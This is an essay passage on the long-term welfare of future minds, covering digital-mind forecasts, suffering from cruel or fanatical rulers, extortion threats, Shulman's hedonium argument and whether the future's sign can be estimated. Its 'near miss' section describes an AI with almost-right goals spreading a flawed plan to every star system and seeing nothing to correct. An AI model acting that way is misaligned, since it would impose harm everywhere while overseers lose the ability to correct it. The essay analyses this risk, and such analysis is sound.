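*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) gives the most detailed forecasts. In February and March 2025, 67 people answered questions about computer systems that can feel and whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly human. They included 18 digital minds researchers, 18 experts on AI research and policy, and seven professional forecasters. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, and a 20% chance that they will exist by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

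Participants then had to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and say how long digital minds would take to match the combined welfare capacity of various numbers of humans.

| Combined capacity equal to | Median answer | Mean, leaving out "never" |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89 years |
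| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 498 years |

The means are much longer because a few people expected growth to take centuries or millennia. If the median is right, digital minds would soon make up most of the human-scale total. A trillion minds would accumulate a trillion years of experience every year, while all human lives so far add up to only a few trillion years.

The participants were mildly optimistic about how these minds would fare. Their median forecast for collective welfare ten years after the first digital mind was 5, and the mean was 4.4. The scale ran from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as neutral. But about ten of the 52 people who answered (20%) expected collective welfare to be negative, which doesn't mean that the group saw a 20% chance of that result.

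The optimists thought developers might design digital minds to be happy, happy minds might work and sell better, and digital minds might be able to change whatever was hurting them. The pessimists expected developers to optimise for usefulness and obedience, users to treat the minds as tools, and the law to offer no protection. Others worried about boring work and painful training. The median participant expected only 10% of digital minds' welfare to occur before release, because companies can run many copies of a system after training it once. But some thought most or even all of the intense feelings might occur during training, in which case total welfare could be negative even if the released copies felt fine.

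These forecasts cover only one decade and don't cover lock-in. They concern welfare as a whole, so they don't show whether most individual lives would be bad. Caviola and Saad also warn that people who take digital minds seriously were probably more likely to take part.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, gives much lower numbers for a looser category. He counts AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and flexible intelligence, whether or not they feel anything. He estimates that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. In the median case, most are virtual friends, personal assistants and game characters. In the unlikely scenarios with extremely large populations, most are participants in simulations or replacements for office workers.

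The number of virtual friends depends on how many people want one, and the companies that sell them have some reason to make them act cheerful, though acting cheerful doesn't guarantee feeling cheerful. Nothing similar limits the number of workers and simulated people, and perhaps nobody will ever talk to them. The largest populations could therefore have the least protection, which would make a bad majority more likely.

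### Cruel and fanatical rulers

Some people want others to suffer. Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes, and that such people could cause suffering risks if they controlled advanced technology. A ruler who can copy digital minds can make a million copies of one person and hurt each of them, without needing prisons or guards.

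If future AI systems can feel, one person with a computer could inflict suffering on a scale that once required a state. El Mostrador's *Por qué creer que la IA tiene conciencia y sentimientos* (2026) reports that an anonymous programmer built an "AI torture chamber", which feeds chatbots a mathematical pattern linked to descriptions of pain so that they express unbearable anguish. Nobody knows whether the chatbots suffered.

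Sadists are rare, and a sadist with a thousand victims might gain nothing from a thousand more. Sotala and Gloor consider an AI that gives every living person a planet or galaxy to rule without restrictions, and think it practically certain that some would use theirs for cruelty. If 1% of the owners did so and all territories had equal populations, at most about 1% of lives would be bad. Bad lives would be the majority only if the cruel owners' territories held, on average, over 99 times as many minds as the others. War games whose characters can feel might produce populations that large. Players of today's games often kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents, so if such characters existed only to be hurt, they could far outnumber everyone else. But people enjoy today's games even though the characters feel nothing, which suggests that few players would insist on real pain.

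Fanatics may be more dangerous because they can have a reason to punish everyone who breaks their rules. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a later essay by Althaus and co-authors, describes fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. It counts fanaticism as a leading cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the Taiping Rebellion in China and the Second World War. Someone who only wanted to conquer the world could bargain and change his mind, and one contributor to a discussion of the essay asks why such a person would want to inflict extreme, eternal suffering on anyone.

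A commenter with a background in sociology objected that the essay focuses too much on zealots, when the greater danger often comes from ideas that have quietly become normal. The commenter's example was liberal countries' support for the Indonesian massacres of 1965 and 1966, which killed between 500,000 and a million people. A co-author replied that fanatical anti-communism drove that support. That is plausible for Indonesia, but factory farming fits the commenter's view much better, because fanaticism doesn't drive it and it has far more victims.

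Endless punishment would probably reach only a minority, because a group that treats itself as sacred needs members who aren't being punished. Suppose a regime has nine billion believers whose lives each add 1 unit of welfare a year, and keeps one billion heretics alive forever at −20 each. Total welfare falls by 11 billion units a year. But if believers live for a century and others then replace them, after 1,000 years there have been 90 billion good lives and still only one billion bad ones, and the gap keeps growing.

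An ideology could make most lives bad if it imposed suffering on its own followers, for example because it regarded hardship as holy. Such an ideology might also last. *David Althaus's Shortform* suggests that malevolence and fanaticism could survive even a long period of reflection, because some fanatics would see giving up their beliefs as the greatest possible evil. They might instead use AGI to make the world fit their beliefs.

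### Subjects who approve

MacAskill points out that a dictator could design subjects who sincerely approve of the regime. His point seems to count against all this, since a ruler who can choose what people believe might as well make them happy.

When people say their lives are going well, that is usually evidence that it's true, because most people in agony would say something different. But if approval is built into a subject, so that she would praise the regime in any circumstances, her praise is not evidence of how she feels.

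Suppose a designer makes a worker who is in pain most of the day but believes her pain serves a great cause and would refuse any offer to end it. Like the painter in chronic pain, she has a bad life by the balance of feeling but a good one by the other two standards.

In ordinary life too, people's satisfaction with their lives can differ from how they feel. Sotala and Gloor discuss a study of slum residents in Calcutta, who were more satisfied with their lives than outsiders might expect. One mother who had lost two daughters took joy in her surviving son, her marriage and her daily prayers. But the study mostly measured satisfaction rather than feelings. Other research links satisfaction mainly to material prosperity, and feelings to autonomy, respect and having people to count on in an emergency. A dictatorship could make its subjects rich and satisfied while denying them most of what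 makes people feel good.

Designing people to approve of their ruler might even remove one of the ruler's reasons to treat them well. Most rulers have to keep their subjects at least somewhat content to prevent revolt, but this reason disappears if loyalty no longer depends on how people live. The subjects could still have good lives, since making them happy might take few resources, but this would depend on whether the ruler cared or whether happy people worked better. Their approval alone gives us little reason to expect that most of their lives would be good or that most would be bad.

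### Threats between powerful agents

If one powerful agent cares about suffering, a rival could threaten to create suffering minds unless it gets what it wants. The more the first agent cares, the better the threat works.

A threat causes suffering only if the target refuses and the rival then carries it out. If rivals make 100 threats, targets refuse ten, and rivals carry out half of those, only five lead to suffering. Each of the five might be extremely bad, since a rival who wants to frighten a compassionate target will choose intense suffering. But the minds made to suffer are useless to the rival for anything else, so they could be the majority across history only if the rival used most of its resources to punish a refusal instead of pursuing its own goals.

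The suffering would also normally end with the dispute. It could continue if the rival had bound itself to carry out the threat in order to make it believable, or if new disputes kept arising. Even then, threats seem more likely to produce astronomical suffering alongside a larger number of good lives than to make most lives bad. A secure singleton would have no rivals left to threaten unless it encountered aliens.

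### Goals that are almost right

An AI whose goals have nothing to do with human values might fill space with machines that feel nothing, which would add no good or bad lives. An AI whose goals are almost right would deliberately fill space with minds, and the result could be far worse if it made one serious mistake about what is good for them. Bostrom calls this "flawed realization", and people who work on suffering risks often call it a "near miss".

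Sotala and Gloor give a historical example of how the mistake might arise. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams, which they thought more important to avoid than the pain. An AI that learned its values from historical records might give such ideas too much weight and enforce them everywhere. The error could also be purely technical. An AI with a complete description of what humans value might, through a small accident, start to minimise it.

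A near miss could reach nearly everyone, because the AI would use the same plan in every star system, and it could last, because the AI would see nothing to correct. It is less clear that most of the lives would be bad. Sotala and Gloor appeal to the "Anna Karenina principle", under which many things have to go right at once and one failure can spoil the whole. It is named after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. For example, if a good life needs 20 things and an AI has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, it has only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right.

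But people who lack several important things can still have good lives, as the Calcutta study suggests. An AI that understood food, friendship and health but neglected variety might create dull but pleasant lives. To make most lives bad, the flaw would have to outweigh everything the AI got right. Lasting harms can do this in people like us. On average, people never fully recover from disability, widowhood or divorce, while the boost from marriage or a new job fades almost completely. A flaw that adds a permanent source of pain therefore seems much more dangerous than one that leaves out a source of pleasure.

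### What would remove these causes

Wider moral concern would address indifference most directly. If the people or AIs in charge gave weight to every mind that can suffer, they would look for workers that feel no pain and refuse to run cruel experiments. Support for this is mixed. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) cites a 2021–2023 survey of 3,500 Americans in which 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI and 69% supported banning its development. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), about half of AI practitioners and about half of the public strongly rejected the idea that AI models can think or be conscious, now or in future, and 42% of practitioners strongly rejected the idea that AI will ever need protections like human rights.

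Companies also disagree. The AI developer Anthropic has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models" in its terms, Zvi reports in *Arguments About AI Consciousness Remain Highly Motivated and At Best Overconfident*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, thinks such concern is misplaced because current systems can't suffer. But he says that if consciousness began to emerge in training, he would call for everyone to stop AI development until they could design it out, according to the L.A. Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026).

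Suleyman's approach would prevent digital suffering by never creating minds that can feel, and Anthropic's would protect such minds if they exist. Either could work. In the worst case, companies create these minds by the billion while sincerely believing that they feel nothing, and McClelland doubts that anyone will be able to test this reliably for a long time. Caviola and Saad's participants expected the public to underestimate digital minds' capacity for welfare, but leaned only slightly towards thinking that a moratorium on digital minds until 2040 would be good.

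People in power have to care about suffering before they lock anything in, and factory farming shows how little such concern may achieve when cruelty is profitable. Designs that need no suffering would be more dependable, because even an indifferent owner would use them if they cost no more. Caring about suffering can also make an agent easier to threaten, so it needs to be combined with agreements against extortion and a firm policy of refusing demands.

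Sotala and Gloor suggest guarding against near misses by giving an AI a simpler fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety checks. They also cite a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky to build AIs that never contain a full description of human values, so that no small error could reverse it.

The table describes each source as if it had come about, and doesn't cover how likely that is. "Majority" refers to whether most lives would be bad while the source operates.

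| Source | Reach | Majority | Duration | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering workers | Potentially almost all minds | Likely if they feel distress and little joy | As long as the AI needs them | Workers that feel nothing or work for pleasure; moral concern for digital minds |
| Mind crime | Potentially most minds | Unclear; depends on what the AI simulates | Probably until the research is done | Limits on simulating minds that can feel |
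| Factory farming | Most animals that people raise | Likely | Until substitutes are cheaper or concern for animals grows | Cheap cultured meat; legal protection for animals |
| Sadistic rulers | Usually a minority | Unlikely unless they mass-produce victims | As long as they hold power | Keeping malevolent people out of power; a ban on owning minds |
| Fanatical punishment | The condemned | Unlikely by head count, possible by welfare sum | Potentially endless | Limits on punishment; institutions that no single creed controls |
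| Holy suffering | Nearly all subjects | Likely by the balance of feeling | As long as the creed survives | Freedom to leave; no designed approval |
| Threats | Usually a minority | Unlikely | Usually until the dispute ends | Agreements against extortion; refusal to give in |
| Near misses | Nearly all minds | Depends on the flaw | Potentially endless | Fallback goals; the ability to correct the AI |

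## Would a lasting future be good on balance?

Many people who want humanity to last assume that most future lives would be good. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, finds this assumption in several well-known papers. Some of them measure the value of survival in years of civilisation and others in numbers of people, and neither measure can be negative. But a few writers have argued for the assumption.

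### Ability and use

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from an estimate of how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about $10^{13}$ stars, and if each supported ten billion biological humans, $10^{23}$ people could live there at once. For total wellbeing to be positive, a civilisation that can settle so much space must also be able to give people decent lives, and it must do so for most of the minds it creates.

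Bostrom argues only that such a civilisation would probably be able to provide at least the minimum conditions for a life worth living. He considers it a modest assumption that future lives would be worthwhile, since people commonly suppose that most present lives already are.

The claim about ability is hard to dispute because it sets a low bar. Bostrom notes that Bill Gates doesn't seem to have a dramatically better life than many people with far less money, so great wealth may not produce great happiness, but a life can be above zero without great happiness.

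But a civilisation that can make lives good may not do so. Rich countries could afford to give every farmed chicken more space and a healthier body, and mostly they don't. People who control their own conditions will usually make their lives tolerable if they can, but a digital worker that owns nothing depends on its owner's choices. If most future minds are in that position, we can infer little from the civilisation's wealth about whether their lives are good.

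### Good intentions

William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* gives a reason to expect people to use their abilities well:

1. People often pursue good things for their own sake, whether for themselves or for others.
2. Hardly anyone pursues bad things for their own sake. Most harm is a side effect of some other goal.
3. So a future close to the best possible one is much more likely than a future close to the worst.

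Jacy discusses a similar argument and adds that technology lets people impose more of their intentions on the universe. MacAskill thinks the worst possible world would be more bad than the best one would be good, but that the best one's greater likelihood outweighs this difference. If the worst were ten times as bad as the best is good, the best would have to be more than ten times as likely to outweigh it.

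Harm can outweigh the good even if nobody intends it. Suppose each customer of a service gains 1 unit of welfare, but serving each one takes ten digital workers who each lose 0.2. Total welfare falls by 1 for every customer, even though nobody wants the workers to suffer and the customers may never think about them.

Comparing the extremes also leaves out the futures in between. Suppose the best future is worth +1,000 and has a 0.1% chance, while the worst is worth −5,000 and has a 0.01% chance. Together they contribute +0.5 to the expected total. If the remaining 99.89% of futures average −1, the expected total falls to about −0.5.

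Intentions may also change. People who can edit their own minds might make themselves less anxious, become more impulsive as a side effect, and then choose the next edit less cautiously. If each generation cared 1% less about strangers than the one before, about 37% of the original concern would remain after 100 generations and about 0.004% after 1,000. Concern could just as well grow, so the possibility of drift is a reason for uncertainty rather than pessimism. An early lock-in would prevent drift but preserve the intentions of whoever held power at the time, who may not be typical.

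The argument is weaker still on a hedonist view, which counts only feelings as welfare. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, MacAskill said that the value of the future may be "quite fragile" on this view, because a civilisation might not care about consciousness or its members might not be conscious. He finds the outlook better if welfare means getting what one wants, because future beings will probably have preferences whether or not they are conscious. The possibility of a civilisation without consciousness brings the expected total closer to zero but doesn't make it negative.

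### Laziness and efficiency

Ben West (2017), in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, describes how someone changed his mind over lunch in 2014. He had expected the future to be bad because of farming. The United States killed about ten billion land animals a year for food, around 30 per person, and technology had made their lives worse. Once farmers could buy synthetic vitamins, they no longer had to let chickens outside, and antibiotics let them pack the birds closer together. His companion, who prefers to stay anonymous, replied with an argument that goes roughly like this:

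1. People are lazy rather than evil, so they cause suffering only when it saves them effort.
2. The most efficient ways of doing things don't seem to involve suffering.
3. As technology improves, people will switch to those ways.
4. People will also make a small effort to avoid suffering, and technology reduces the effort needed.
5. So there will be less net suffering, and the future will be good.

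Cars and trucks replaced mules, and industrial machines made slavery less useful. Meat grown from cells could do the same to factory farms.

Buhler (2023) argues in *Future technological progress does NOT correlate with methods that involve less suffering* that machines replaced mules because mules are slow and get tired. Farmers would still have bought tractors if mules had felt nothing. The animal's body was inefficient, and suffering happened to come with it. A digital mind doesn't have a mule's body, so these examples give us no reason to expect that efficient digital minds won't suffer.

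In a comment on Buhler's essay, West cited quicksort, a standard, very fast way to sort a list. It presumably involves no suffering, and he would expect a sorting program that suffered to be slower. He didn't know whether this carries over to more complex programs. Buhler was sympathetic, but replied that suffering can be useful for reasons other than motivation, as in an experiment on how minds respond to pain. West answered that a few such cases wouldn't be enough, because the future would be bad only if most computation involved suffering.

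Both points seem right. Buhler's point removes most of the support that history seemed to give the argument, but he doesn't claim that suffering will be efficient in general. West himself has become more worried since 2017 that suffering might be useful. Buhler also accepts that technology makes suffering easier to avoid, although he considers this a weak reason for optimism on its own.

Even if suffering declines, the future might not be good on balance. Suppose this century's balance of good and bad is −100 and each later century is half as bad as the one before. Things improve forever, yet the sum approaches −200 and never becomes positive. When a reader asked West about this step, he said he had assumed that steady improvement would eventually lead to a positive balance.

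Workers that feel nothing can neither suffer nor be happy, so if efficiency removes feeling altogether, total welfare stays close to what it was before. In reply to a similar comment, West said that even a small chance of good lives would then make the expected value positive. That follows only if bad lives are even less likely, or less intense.

### Matter arranged to feel

The largest amounts of happiness and suffering might not come from people or workers at all. Carl Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, imagines computers designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, which he calls "hedonium", and others designed to produce as much pain as possible, "dolorium". Let $H$ be the pleasure that hedonium produces per joule and $D$ the pain that dolorium produces per joule. His argument for optimism has three premises:

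1. Such computers would produce so much feeling per joule that all other minds would hardly count.
2. $H$ and $D$ are equal.
3. We should expect civilisations to make more hedonium than dolorium, since even weak benevolence, or some people's wish for their own pleasure, could be enough.

Suppose a civilisation spends a share $x$ of its energy on hedonium and $y$ on dolorium, and its other minds average a welfare of $v$ per joule. Its welfare per joule is

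$$xH - yD + (1-x-y)v.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other minds are miserable, at $v = -1$, and that $H$ and $D$ are both one million. If hedonium gets 0.01% of the energy, it contributes +100, while all the other minds contribute about −1. Without any dolorium, a hedonium share of just over one part in a million is enough to make the total positive. But if dolorium also gets 0.011%, it contributes −110, and the total is about −11. How the other 99.98% of the energy is used makes almost no difference to the sign.

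Shulman expects by default that a given amount of computation could produce as much pleasure as pain, because both seem to involve memory, reflection and decision-making. In animals, the worst pain may well be stronger than the greatest pleasure, because a deadly injury prevents far more offspring than one mating produces, but an engineer designing minds wouldn't have to copy that pattern.

The commenter Gwern objected that a body can go wrong in far more ways than it can go right, and that pain is much easier to induce in people than pleasure. Shulman replied that evolution tied pain to damage because this was useful, and artificial minds don't need the same link. This reply is convincing for a computer that does nothing but feel, but less so for minds whose happiness depends on outside events, since someone would have to arrange those events.

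Simon Knutsson (2017) questions whether the comparison means anything. We can't say whether a joule produces more fear or more pride without a unit for each. One proposed unit is the smallest difference in feeling that someone can notice, but a computer that produced huge numbers of such differences might not seem to suffer especially badly. Knutsson also points out that $H$ and $D$ leave out the cost of designing and building the hardware. Dolorium could be easier to create than hedonium even if both were equally efficient to run.

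On some views of pleasure, the symmetry fails completely. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* cites the Epicurean idea that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone. Hedonium's value could then never exceed zero, and any dolorium would make the optimised part of the total negative. A less extreme asymmetry can also make the result negative. If $D$ is ten times $H$, this happens even when a civilisation makes nine times as much hedonium as dolorium, because $9 - 10 = -1$.

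It is also unclear whether anyone would make much hedonium or dolorium. Another commenter on Shulman's post argued that competition would favour groups that spend their energy on growth instead. The same commenter expected the amounts of hedonium and dolorium to rise together, because a powerful group that wants hedonium gives its rivals a reason to threaten it with dolorium. Someone replied by asking whether such threats would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure.

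Promises have one advantage over threats, because people have to keep a promise when a bargain succeeds but carry out a threat only when a bargain fails. If rivals make 100 promises and 100 threats, and 90% of each succeed, they have to create 90 batches of hedonium and would create at most ten of dolorium. But a successful threat takes almost no resources, so a ruthless group might make many more threats than promises.

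Shulman's argument therefore gives a reason for optimism if happiness and suffering share a common scale and take about the same resources to produce. In that case, a small amount of benevolence could outweigh a great deal of careless harm. But the argument applies only to the sum of welfare. It has no clear effect on the count of good and bad lives, because nobody can say how many lives a block of hedonium contains.

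### What moral progress supports

A more familiar reason for hope is that far fewer children die than in the past, and people live longer and may be less violent. The philosopher Peter Singer also argues that our "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests we take into account, has grown from the tribe to all of humanity. *Axiological Cluelessness* grants that these trends make a good initial case for a positive future.

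The trends are less clear for happiness itself. Jacy cites the General Social Survey, which shows little change in Americans' happiness since 1972 apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic. People can live longer and more safely without enjoying each year more, though the extra years still add to total happiness if they are good.

A commenter on West's essay called moral change slow and patchy, and estimated that about 30 million people live in slavery today, compared with three million in the United States at the peak. That compares the whole world with one country. Thirty million is about 0.4% of the world's population, while slaves made up more than a tenth of the US population just before the Civil War. Still, the figures show that a practice can become rare and illegal and still have many victims.

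The historical record suggests that life has got worse for animals. Factory farming arose during the same centuries in which legal slavery ended, and the number of farmed animals has grown much faster than the number of people. If these animals' lives are bad and count for much, total welfare may have fallen during the period that people usually cite as evidence of progress.

The causes of past progress also matter. Another commenter on West's essay argued that moral concern came first, and that people started working on cultured meat because factory farming troubled them. Jacy notes that people have often also had selfish reasons to behave better, since extending rights can increase the supply of labour. A commenter on Buhler's essay suggested that new technology reduced competition for resources, which left groups freer to care about outsiders. If so, an AI arms race or a rush to claim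 space could reverse some of the gains.

We also risk judging history by the values that won out. Many people in the past would have hated what their descendants came to believe, and almost any society that measures the past against its own values will find that history was moving towards those values.

The record gives decent evidence that humans can improve conditions for other humans, especially those who can vote, strike, fight or argue for themselves, but much less evidence about beings that can do none of these things. It also covers only a few centuries, and a lock-in could stop progress before it reached anyone else.

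### Weighing both sides

Jacy collected arguments on both sides in 2022, and many of them come in pairs.

| Subject | Reason to expect a positive total | Reason to expect a negative total |
|---|---|---|
| History | Humans have reduced violence, disease and poverty | Humans have a long record of harming each other and animals |
| Intentions | People seem to want good things more than bad ones | Desires for power, status and novelty often harm others |
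| Evolution | It can favour altruism, especially towards descendants | It spreads genes, often at the expense of welfare |
| Power | Those who can suffer may be able to protect themselves | Those who can suffer may be unable to leave or resist |
| Bargaining | Cooperation benefits those who take part | Suffering can serve as a threat |

The same evidence can support either side. Factory farming is a side effect that better methods could remove, but people could end it now and choose not to, which shows what they are willing to accept. Jacy warns against counting such evidence twice and divides it among the relevant arguments.

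Whether a lasting future would be good on balance seems to depend most on how much power future minds have over their own lives. If most of them can refuse work, move away or change their own feelings, they have the motive and the means to make their lives good. Otherwise, how good their lives are depends on how others treat them. Jacy thinks small, strange minds with no political power are likely to be numerous, and that people have shown very little concern for such minds so far.

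Jacy also scored the arguments and combined the scores in several ways. The result was highly negative in about 30% of the combinations, weakly negative in 40%, weakly positive in 30% and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe methods of combining scores, so they don't mean the future has a 70% chance of being bad.

The method used to combine the scores can easily change the sign of the result. Suppose three arguments for a good future score +3 each and one against scores −5. Adding the scores gives +4. But if each extra point means an argument is ten times as strong, the arguments in favour total 3,000 and the one against counts for 100,000, so the result is −97,000. Jacy tells readers to take all such estimates with "golf balls of salt" and concludes only that the expected value of human expansion isn't highly positive.

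### How likely is a locked-in negative total?

To estimate the chance of a long future locked into a negative total, we can multiply three probabilities:

$$P = L \times K \times N.$$

Here $L$ is the chance of a very long future, $K$ is the chance of a durable lock-in if the future is very long, and $N$ is the chance that the total is negative if both happen. With illustrative values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05, their product is 1%. If $N$ is 0.01, the product falls to 0.2%, and if $N$ is 0.2, it rises to 4%. The arguments in this section are mostly about $N$, and none seems strong enough to rule out any value in that range.

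The other two numbers are also guesses. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that humanity might last hundreds of thousands of years, like a typical mammal species, or hundreds of trillions if it settles space. He gave some probability to each, and some to extinction within the coming centuries. The lock-in estimates by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cover only whether a stable society is feasible.

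Estimating $N$ from how often long futures in general turn out badly would be a mistake, because the events that cause lock-in may also make life worse. Suppose a ruthless group takes over in 10% of long futures. Its rule becomes permanent in 80% of those futures, and the total is negative in 40% of them. In the other 90% of long futures, lock-in has a 36% chance and a negative total has a 1% chance. Across all long futures, lock-in has a 40% chance and a negative total about a 5% chance. Multiplying these two averages together and then by 0.5, as before, gives 1%. But the correct answer is about 1.8%, because bad futures are more likely to be permanent.

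The formula also leaves out negative totals that arise without lock-in, including those of short histories. Suppose half of all histories are short and 30% of those end with a negative total. Short histories would then add 15 percentage points to the probability of a negative total, far more than the 1% from locked-in futures. But most of them would contain only a tiny fraction of the suffering in a long, locked-in future.

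A low probability of a bad future doesn't guarantee a positive expected total either. With the original values, 20% of histories are long and locked in. The bad ones make up 1% of all histories and the good ones 19%. Their combined expected total is negative if the bad ones are more than 19 times as bad as the good ones are good.

### Published estimates

The published numbers below measure different things, and none of them is an estimate of the probability that bad lives will outnumber good ones across all of history.

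Sotala and Gloor argued in 2017 that suffering risks are about as likely as extinction risks. They count some futures where most people are happy as suffering risks.

The same year, a commenter called Brian replied to West's essay with a rough estimate of the chance that the future will have negative net value. He put the chance that the future will be very alien to human values at perhaps over 80%, and guessed that half of such futures would be negative. That makes the chance of a negative future at least 40%. He added that the expected value could still be positive by many readers' standards, because the few futures with human-like values might be very good. These are one person's guesses, and the 50% mostly reflects ignorance about alien futures.

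MacAskill has estimated the expected value of the future as a share of the best it could be, assuming that humanity survives. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, he put it below 1% in his 2022 book, later moved closer to 10%, and then settled on 5–10%. These estimates don't show how likely he thinks a negative future is. If the best future counts as +1, an empty one as 0, and one as bad as the best is good as −1, an expected value of 10% could come from a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of an empty one, or from a 55% chance of +1 and a 45% chance of −1.

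Caviola and Saad's 2025 survey is the closest of these to a poll on this question. About a fifth of respondents expected digital minds to have negative welfare overall, but they were asked only about the first ten years after such minds appear.

Together, these estimates make it hard to defend a probability near zero or near one that the long-term future will be bad on balance, but they don't support a precise figure.

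### Can anyone estimate the sign?

*Axiological Cluelessness* argues that we may know nothing about whether the distant future will be good. The paper describes this strong form of cluelessness as plausible. It describes a weaker form as probable, in which we are uncertain enough that we need to account for the uncertainty in our decisions.

One of its arguments, from the philosopher Karl Popper, is that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends heavily on what people discover, and nobody can fully predict a discovery without already having made it.

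The preprint also reviews how quickly forecasts get worse. Philip Tetlock spent 20 years studying expert predictions about politics and economics, and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Some demographers think population forecasts shouldn't go beyond about 30 years. Superforecasters, the most accurate known forecasters, made errors roughly twice as large a year before an event as just before it. The preprint concludes from this that forecasts over thousands or millions of years would be worthless.

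If we really had no information, it continues, we should treat good and bad futures as equally likely. Every utopia would have an equally plausible dystopian counterpart, so the expected total would be zero.

We can sometimes predict a tendency without being able to predict the details. Nobody in 1700 could have predicted anaesthetics, but someone could reasonably have guessed that people with more medical knowledge would try to reduce their own pain. A civilisation that works to make itself happy also seems more plausible than one that works just as hard to make itself miserable. That small difference gives us some reason to think good futures are likelier than bad ones, although we can infer little from it about minds that have no say in how they live.

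The preprint's own replies to objections also break the symmetry. To the claim that human lives are rarely bad overall, it replies that most wild animals may experience more suffering than enjoyment, that evolution can favour painful feelings, and that optimism may lead us to underestimate the risk of astronomical suffering. If these points are any evidence for pessimism, we can weigh them against the evidence for optimism, so we aren't completely ignorant.

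An expected total of exactly zero is also very sensitive to small changes in probability. Suppose the future contains $10^{28}$ lives, either all good or all bad. If $p$ is the probability that they are good, the expected number of good lives minus bad ones is $10^{28}(2p-1)$. This is zero at $p = 50\%$, but $10^{26}$ at 50.5% and $-10^{26}$ at 49.5%. Someone who can't tell these probabilities apart can't claim to know that the expected total is zero.

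Lock-in could reduce how far ahead we need to forecast. Predictions about the more distant future are less accurate because the world keeps changing. If its main features become fixed this century, predicting who will hold power in 2100, and what they will want, would tell us a lot about the next million years. Tetlock's results suggest that we'd be bad at this, but it is far easier than forecasting a million years of change without lock-in.

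In *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (*Ergo*, 2026), Hayden Wilkinson argues that the future's expected total value may be undefined, even if every possible future is finite. He imagines life spreading to groups of galaxies so far apart that a disaster in one can't reach the others. Each settlement may die out or found a new one. If new settlements appear at least as fast as old ones die, enormous futures remain likely enough that the average size is infinite. Life in those futures might be good or bad, so the calculation becomes infinity minus infinity, which has no answer.

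A simple curve shows how this happens. In what Wilkinson calls the Agnesi game, the probability density of a total $v$ is

$$p(v) = \frac{1}{\pi(1+v^2)}.$$

The curve is symmetric around zero, so its average might seem to be zero. But the positive totals up to some size $M$ contribute

$$\int_0^M v\,p(v)\,dv = \frac{\ln(1+M^2)}{2\pi},$$

which is about 0.7 when $M$ is 10, 2.2 when it is 1,000 and 4.4 when it is a million. It grows without limit, and so does the negative side. If we stop both sides at the same size they cancel, but if we let the positive side run twice as far as the negative one, the result approaches 0.22 instead of zero. Nothing in the curve tells us where to stop.

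One might object that settlements can't keep multiplying forever, or that some physical event could destroy all of them at once. Wilkinson replies that we can't be certain of either. As long as his model has any chance of being right, the expected value of the whole future remains undefined.

We can still estimate how likely the total is to be positive. In the Agnesi game, the probability is exactly 50%. Wilkinson thinks the real odds favour a positive total, because a civilisation is more likely to aim for its descendants' happiness than their misery, and more likely to succeed than chance would suggest. He accepts that someone more pessimistic could lean the other way. In the lopsided version of his model, positive totals could be three times as likely as negative ones of the same size. The chance of a positive total would then be 75%, but the expected total would still be undefined.

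If we set a maximum size for good and bad futures, the expected total exists again, but its value depends on those limits. In that model, very large futures up to a size $M$ contribute an amount roughly proportional to $\sqrt{M}$. With odds of three to one in favor of good futures, the expected total is positive if the two limits are equal, but negative if the limit for bad futures is more than about nine times the limit for good ones.

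Wilkinson still thinks it would be absurd to conclude that no future is better than another. Making good lives more likely and bad ones less likely seems like an improvement, even if neither option has an expected value. He argues that a stronger theory of risk may be able to rank them.

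## What different moral views conclude

Sotala and Gloor think classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness minus total suffering, would avoid pan-generational net suffering "under all circumstances". They might still accept an astronomical suffering outcome, or a temporary net suffering outcome, if it were unavoidable in bringing about even more happiness. For a classical utilitarian, $10^{20}$ happy lives can exactly offset $10^{20}$ miserable ones, so any amount of misery is acceptable if enough happiness comes with it.

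A classical utilitarian always chooses an empty future over one whose total welfare would be negative. But Sotala and Gloor define the outcome by counting lives, so total welfare can be positive even when most lives are bad. The earlier population, with 60 lives at −1 and 40 at +10, has a total of +340, and a classical utilitarian would prefer it to an empty world.

Nobody can undo a bad past, so a classical utilitarian may have to choose a good future that still leaves total well-being across all of history negative.

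Classical utilitarians would also accept some risk of net suffering. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of producing total welfare of +100 and a 10% chance of −100. The expected total is +80, so someone who maximises expected welfare would go ahead, despite a 10% chance of the outcome they supposedly avoid under all circumstances.

Theories on which knowledge, friendship or getting what one wants also matter usually lead to similar conclusions, because people in agony rarely have much of any of these. The worker designed to approve of her own pain is an exception, because her life might count as good if welfare means getting what one wants.

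### When a positive total is no excuse

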